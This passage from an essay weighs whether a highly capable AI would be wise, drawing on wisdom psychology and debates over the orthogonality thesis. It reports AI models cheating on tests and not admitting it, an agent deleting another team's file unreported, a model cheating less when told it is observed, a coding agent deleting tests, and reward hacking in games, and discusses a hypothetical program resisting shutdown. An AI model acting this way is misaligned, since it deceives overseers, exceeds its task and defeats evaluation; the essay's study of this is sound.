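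Johnson and colleagues worry about this in training as well. Developers usually reward a model for its answers, so a model can learn to produce what a wise person would say without reasoning like one. How much this matters depends on the definition of wisdom, because such a model could still contain wisdom as the Berlin group defines it but wouldn't be wise in Ardelt's sense.

Researchers could use pairs of dilemmas to test whether a model is only imitating the style of good advice. In one version of the bedtime letter, the husband might be lonely, and in the other he might lock the bedroom door to keep his wife in. A good adviser would suggest a compromise in the first case and help the wife get to safety in the second. A model that had learned only the style would recommend talking it over in both.

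### Advice and conduct

A person or model that passed that test as an adviser might still behave badly. We can now compare AI systems' advice with their conduct more directly, because many of them work as agents that carry out tasks themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most didn't admit it when asked. They cheated even though any of them could probably have explained well why a student shouldn't cheat on an exam.

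In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed AI models' cheating rates across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates don't measure wisdom, because a model can follow the rules of a task as its developers trained it to and still give poor advice when good rules conflict. Some of the scenarios do involve a little of what we expect from a wise person. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using, and didn't report it. A wise person would have considered the other team, but someone could do that just by being careful.

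Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a test of how agents behave. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%).

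These results are tentative, as peralice stresses, and come from one unusual situation. But they complicate the idea that AI lacks the metacognitive side of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues list adapting to context as one of the skills involved, and Fable 5.2 seems to have adapted to this context very well. Still, most of us would consider a person who behaved honestly mainly when someone was watching shrewd rather than wise. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but a model could still work out that it is being tested.

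## Does the evidence from people show that a capable AI need not be wise?

Nobody can yet test an AI far more capable than today's, so people who argue about what one would be like often reason from human beings. Some point out that brilliant people can be foolish or cruel, while others think that knowledge and intellect have made people better on the whole. Both are arguing about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis.

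Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

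Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. To show how much this leaves out, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be excellent at planning either way.

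Intelligence in this sense is closer to rationality as Stanovich measures it, which takes people's goals as given, than to what IQ tests measure. When Newton bought back into the South Sea Company, he predicted badly, so by Bostrom's standard he was acting unintelligently, however high his IQ would have been. The weak correlations between IQ and wisdom scores therefore don't bear directly on Bostrom's thesis. The correlation between rationality and wisdom would be more relevant, but that figure is missing.

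Bostrom's thesis is also about goals, so what it implies about wisdom depends on how wisdom is defined. If wisdom requires good aims, as most wisdom researchers think, then a superintelligent AI whose final goal is to count grains of sand isn't wise, and the thesis implies that a capable AI need not be wise. If wisdom is only a set of good strategies for messy problems, that AI might be very wise, and a system without such strategies would probably fail at much of what it tried to do. The dispute is mostly about whether a capable AI would have good aims, so from here on "wise" includes having good aims.

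### Does real intelligence include judging one's goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that machines will escape our control, they mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. When they claim that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without examining the goal itself.

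They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. People can also reconsider their goals on ethical grounds, so an intellect that greatly exceeded ours should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that plays Go. Writers on AI risk expect such a program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume the program can have the first two thoughts but not the third.

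Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could have all these thoughts and still carry on as before. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

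More intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this, because intelligence also helps an agent reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "leading to more paperclips", then the statement that protecting ecosystems is better is also false. The machine might still change its goal under pressure. In another of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine agrees to care about ecosystems instead, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine agrees only because that leads to more paperclips.

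The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal. That is true by definition, but it assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal, which it uses to judge all the others. It leaves open whether the systems people build will have goals of this kind.

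Häggström suggests that people keep reconsidering their lives because they don't know exactly what they want. A machine with similarly unclear goals might reconsider them too, but it wouldn't necessarily end up with good ones. So the fact that people revise their goals is some reason to think a machine could, but only a weak reason to think that doing so would make it wise.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about whether a capable AI must be wise. Müller and Cannon grant that a system with only instrumental intelligence could be highly capable and do a lot of damage, but they doubt that it could threaten humanity's existence in the way the standard argument assumes. Such a system would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

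### The argument from human examples

Müller and Cannon use human psychology to argue against orthogonality. Others start from cases of intelligence without wisdom. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that an AI system's intelligence, its ability to pursue a goal, is separate from its wisdom, its ability to judge whether anyone should pursue that goal. In one example, a person with back pain keeps taking painkillers, which work well but let an injury get worse. In another, a coding agent told to clean up a software project deletes the tests that would have revealed the project's faults.

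Chang is answering what the paper calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, which implies that wisdom is just a high degree of intelligence. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would think about the long term, consider other people and avoid irreversible harm, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

Chang argues in part that intelligence can't imply wisdom because the orthogonality thesis is true. This is circular, because anyone who thinks intelligence brings wisdom already rejects that thesis. Chang's examples are more useful, but a defender of the link between intelligence and wisdom could say the coding agent wasn't intelligent enough, since a good engineer would have known what the instruction meant. Chang also points out that problems such as sycophancy have persisted as language models have become much more capable. This is evidence about machines, though it can't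 show that the problems will persist at every level of ability.

Chang supports the distinction with stories about Odysseus, surgeons and whistleblowers, and cites no psychological studies of wisdom. An argument that did use those studies would go like this:

1. In people, intelligence and wisdom come apart.
2. They are therefore distinct properties.
3. Because they are distinct, they can also come apart in machines.
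4. A capable AI therefore need not be wise.

Intelligence does not guarantee wisdom in people. One clear case of an intelligent but unwise person is enough to show this, however strongly the two are correlated. Even if the correlation were .90, about 14% of people in the upper half on intelligence would be in the lower half on wisdom. The actual average correlation is .12, which suggests that such people are common.

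The case has to be clear, however. The best examples are people who predict and plan very well in pursuit of bad aims, like a fraudster who keeps a scheme going for decades. A low score on a wisdom test isn't enough, because the person may have been tired or said little. A person with a high IQ who plans badly isn't a clear case either if "intelligence" is used in Bostrom's sense, which includes skill at planning.

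Extending this evidence from people to machines is harder to defend. One property may vary without another in one kind of thing but not in a different kind. People of the same height can differ in weight, for example, but the diameter of a solid steel ball determines its weight. Perhaps the only practical way to build a very capable AI also makes it wise.

Whole brain emulation, which would mean copying a particular person's brain in software, would avoid this problem. Bostrom suggests that the copy might inherit the person's motives. If this is possible, a faithful copy of the fraudster would presumably be as clever and as dishonest as the original. Human examples would then show directly that a machine of human-level intelligence need not be wise. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI companies build their systems in a different way.

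The conclusion that a capable AI need not be wise is also modest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against confusing the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible with the claim that it is likely. Similarly, someone who knows only that an intelligent fraudster exists can't tell whether one intelligent person in ten is dishonest or one in a million. Correlations help answer that question, at least for people.

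### Could wisdom appear above the human range?

Someone who believes that wisdom follows from intelligence can accept everything about the fraudster and still argue that it follows only above a level of intelligence that no human has reached.

Evidence from people can't refute the idea that intelligence turns into wisdom at some very high level. Someone who had only ever seen water between 10 and 90 degrees might reasonably conclude that heating only makes it hotter, and would be wrong about what happens at 100. But they would also have no reason to predict boiling. Similarly, we need an explanation of why intelligence would turn into wisdom before we predict that it will.

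Myers and Everett mention Socrates, who argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant, who based moral agency on reason. If Socrates was right, even a fraudster who takes widowed people's savings must be ignorant of something, and a mind that knew enough would be good. The fraudster seems to know well what the loss does to the victims, so a follower of Socrates has to explain what the fraudster doesn't know.

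Supporters of the orthogonality thesis can also argue for it without human examples. *General purpose intelligence* first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. It then argues that if humans can build AI with human-level intelligence, they can give it any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

We can see the appeal of this approach by imagining a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Someone asks it how to make as many paperclips as possible, and a second machine carries out its answer. Together, the two machines pursue paperclips very intelligently. A defender of the link would have to explain why the first machine couldn't answer accurately or would refuse to. Müller and Cannon might say that a system intelligent enough to give such answers would also ask whether it should. It might,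 but its next action would depend on its goals.

### The opposite argument

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from human history. In the 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson argues that education has improved people's goals as well as helping people achieve them, for example by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He thinks that most of the best scientists and philosophers despised the Nazis, and that this helped the Allies win the war. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent. He calls this view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

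The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles, and it also fits the data. Statisticians can represent a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0 is a right angle, and the .22 correlation between intelligence and the Berlin wisdom test is an angle of about 77 degrees.

Bostrom doesn't mean "orthogonal" in this statistical sense, though. In a comment under *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a reader replies to Aaronson that the thesis rules out only a necessary connection between intelligence and goals, and that the two may well be connected in some real systems. Aaronson mentions the physicist Pascual Jordan, who helped found quantum mechanics and joined the Nazi Party, as an exception among great scientists. One exception disproves the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it matters much less to Aaronson's claim about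 what usually happens.

Aaronson's evidence for that claim isn't very strong. Many of the scientists he lists were Jewish, and they would have had good reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their intelligence. Schools teach values as well as skills, so the benefits of education may not come from greater intelligence. Aaronson may also no longer hold the same view. In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, he writes that he failed to see as far ahead as its authors and should update his views. He also announces a debate about orthogonality with one of them, Nate Soares.

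Psychological studies find that intelligence and wisdom correlate positively in people, and there is some evidence that wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence. These findings might seem to offer better evidence for Aaronson's side, and to suggest that a machine far more intelligent than any human would also be far wiser.

The evidence on whether intelligence is necessary for wisdom doesn't support this conclusion. If it is necessary, a highly intelligent AI has at most met one requirement for wisdom, so it wouldn't have to be wise.

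The correlation seems more promising, but it predicts surprisingly little. In a straight-line prediction, we multiply the number of standard deviations by which someone is above average in intelligence by the correlation. Suppose an AI is 6 standard deviations above the human average, the equivalent of an IQ of 190:

.22 × 6 ≈ 1.3

If the straight-line relationship between intelligence and wisdom held for a machine more intelligent than almost any human, we would expect the machine to be only 1.3 standard deviations above average in wisdom, or wiser than about 91% of people. Assuming normal distributions, there would still be about a 9% chance that it was less wise than the average person. Correcting for error in the tests could raise the correlation to about .44 and the prediction to 2.6 standard deviations above average. Even then, the machine would probably not be wiser than the wisest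 humans.

We have no good reason to trust the line that far. Only about one person in a billion is 6 standard deviations above average, or about eight people alive today. In the sample of 298 people that Dong and Fournier used to study wisdom, we would expect only about seven to be at least 2 standard deviations above average, so researchers could easily miss a change in the relationship above that point. The predictions in this table all start from the same line, with a slope of .22, and differ only in what happens beyond 2 standard deviations.

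| Above 2 standard deviations, extra intelligence brings | Predicted wisdom at 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extra wisdom at the same rate | 1.3 above average |
| No extra wisdom | 0.4 above average |
| Less wisdom, at the same rate | 0.4 below average |
| One standard deviation of wisdom for each one of intelligence | 4.4 above average |

We can't tell from the available data which of these is right. The second row has a little support, because Glück and Scherpf found that reasoning ability seemed to stop making a difference to wisdom above a certain level. If wisdom appears suddenly at some very high level of intelligence, the last row would be closest.

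The phrase "6 standard deviations above average" has no clear meaning for a machine. A standard deviation on an IQ test measures how much people differ from one another. To place an AI on that scale, we have to assume that all minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes this common picture, in which humans are an important benchmark. Language models don't fit it well, since one that does better than nearly everyone at math can still misjudge why a person feels torn about a decision. We would have to choose which ability to measure before predicting anything about wisdom.

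Häggström faces the same difficulty when he considers whether a superintelligent AI would reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, so he suggests that, "extrapolating wildly," we might expect a superintelligence to do it even more. But he calls the question open and says the answer may depend on how people design the AI.

### What people have in common

Both arguments compare people with one another, but people resemble each other in ways that a machine may not resemble them. Bostrom points out that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains nearly identical in design. They seem very different to us, but they would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

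Every participant in a wisdom study has a body that can be hurt and grew up depending on other people. Nearly all also have the motives of a social species, which Bostrom says might include loyalty to a group, resentment of people who don't do their share, and concern for reputation. He points out that an AI needn't care about any of these.

Some of these motives help people keep their promises. Johnson and colleagues describe how shame and guilt make it unpleasant to let others down, even when nobody would punish it. People who share a culture can expect these feelings in one another, but an AI might not have them. In *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) argues that language models lack embodiment and caring, which he considers core elements of human cognition. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, reasonableness and wisdom.

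Studies that compare people tend to miss the importance of whatever they all share. Researchers studying why some house fires do more damage than others would probably find that building materials and smoke alarms matter. They wouldn't find any correlation with oxygen, because every house is full of it, but a house without oxygen wouldn't burn at all. Similarly, a basic concern for others might be essential to wisdom but explain little of why some people are wiser than others.

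This could also make intelligence seem to matter more for wisdom than it does. Suppose again that wisdom is ability multiplied by concern for others, but that everyone in a study has the same amount of concern. The researchers would find that wisdom rises in exact proportion to ability. But in a machine with no concern for others, wisdom would be 0 at every level of ability.

Ferrari argues that helping others benefits the helper, and intelligent people may also be better at seeing this. But the benefit gives them a reason to be fair only because they need other people. A machine that never needed anyone's help could foresee consequences just as well and have no such reason. Today's AI systems, however, depend on people for electricity and repairs, and their developers can shut them down, so they might have reasons to behave well that would disappear if they became independent.

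The philosopher Peter Railton thinks the connection between intelligence and morality may be deeper than this. According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Railton suggests that people learn to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations in related ways. He bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If machines learned in the same way, it might be hard to remove their moral sensitivity without damaging their other abilities.

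This is a better argument than extrapolating a trend line, because it proposes a mechanism. But it is hard to know whether a machine would have that mechanism. In people, a single problem in brain development might impair both reasoning and concern for others, which would produce the same pattern without either depending on the other. Dung thinks that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in humans.

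We can learn more from how developers produce AI systems. Much of capable models' agreement with people's moral judgments comes from training, and Myers and Everett say that a capable model doesn't show the same agreement if it has had no safety training or if someone has retrained it to remove the effects of that training. We can't learn about this from a correlation among adults, because nobody chooses what rewards a human brain will respond to.

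Some differences between people and machines may count against the view that AI will be unwise. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and the reader who replied to Aaronson thinks this writing has heavily influenced GPT-4. A model might pick up some concern for others from it without having had a childhood or a body. Or it might only learn to write like someone who has that concern.

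### Knowing what is wise and caring about it

A wise person has to know what to do and be moved to do it. A more intelligent machine would probably be better at knowing what to do. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that makes paperclips could know that it ought to stop and still not care.

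In a summary of the same article, Dung compares this to playing for a football team. If your goal is for your team to win, you have a reason to keep that goal, because if it changed you might join the other side and make your old team more likely to lose. You could understand why the other team's supporters want their team to win without wanting the same thing.

People do change their goals after thinking about what is right, so we might expect a machine to do the same. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal to a human drive such as the need for food or oxygen, which people don't revise. The comparison is only partly convincing, because some people go on hunger strike for a cause, which shows that a moral conviction can override even the desire to eat. But most hunger strikers still get hungry, which suggests that reflection can overrule a basic drive more easily than it can remove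 it.

Moral internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths. If both are right, and a superintelligence could discover those truths, it would seem that it must be motivated to act on them. According to Dung, Häggström made this objection to the orthogonality thesis in 2018.

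Both views are popular, but the combination may not be. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Some arguments against orthogonality openly rely on realism. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, for example, gives realism about an 85% chance of being true and says its argument fails without realism.

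Even if both views are true, the conclusion may be less reassuring than it sounds. Dung considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that people could behave like this, but they say the professor isn't making sincere moral judgments, because such judgments have to motivate. By the same reasoning, a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone wouldn't have made a sincere moral judgment. That affects only how we describe the machine, so it wouldn't prevent the killing.

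If fully understanding morality includes being moved by it, we can't assume that intelligence alone provides that understanding. Bostrom argues that a machine could be perfect at planning and prediction and still lack whatever faculty is necessary for it. This would answer an internalist who objected that a superintelligence would surely understand morality fully, and not just talk about it.

We can't learn from human studies whether a machine would have that faculty, but we might from research on how machines learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn more of the reward its developers have defined. Dung describes programs that learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as their developers intended. They were very good at earning reward, but this didn't lead them to a more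 sensible goal.

Dung takes this as some evidence that goals and intelligence are independent in systems built in this way. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a system's training reward may not be the same as its goal, and a video game is much simpler than the real world. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems using almost any reward. If only certain rewards worked, they would limit the goals such a system could have. Those goals might include cooperating with people, since many real-world problems are impossible to solve alone. But a system could also learn to cooperate only as long as it needed to.
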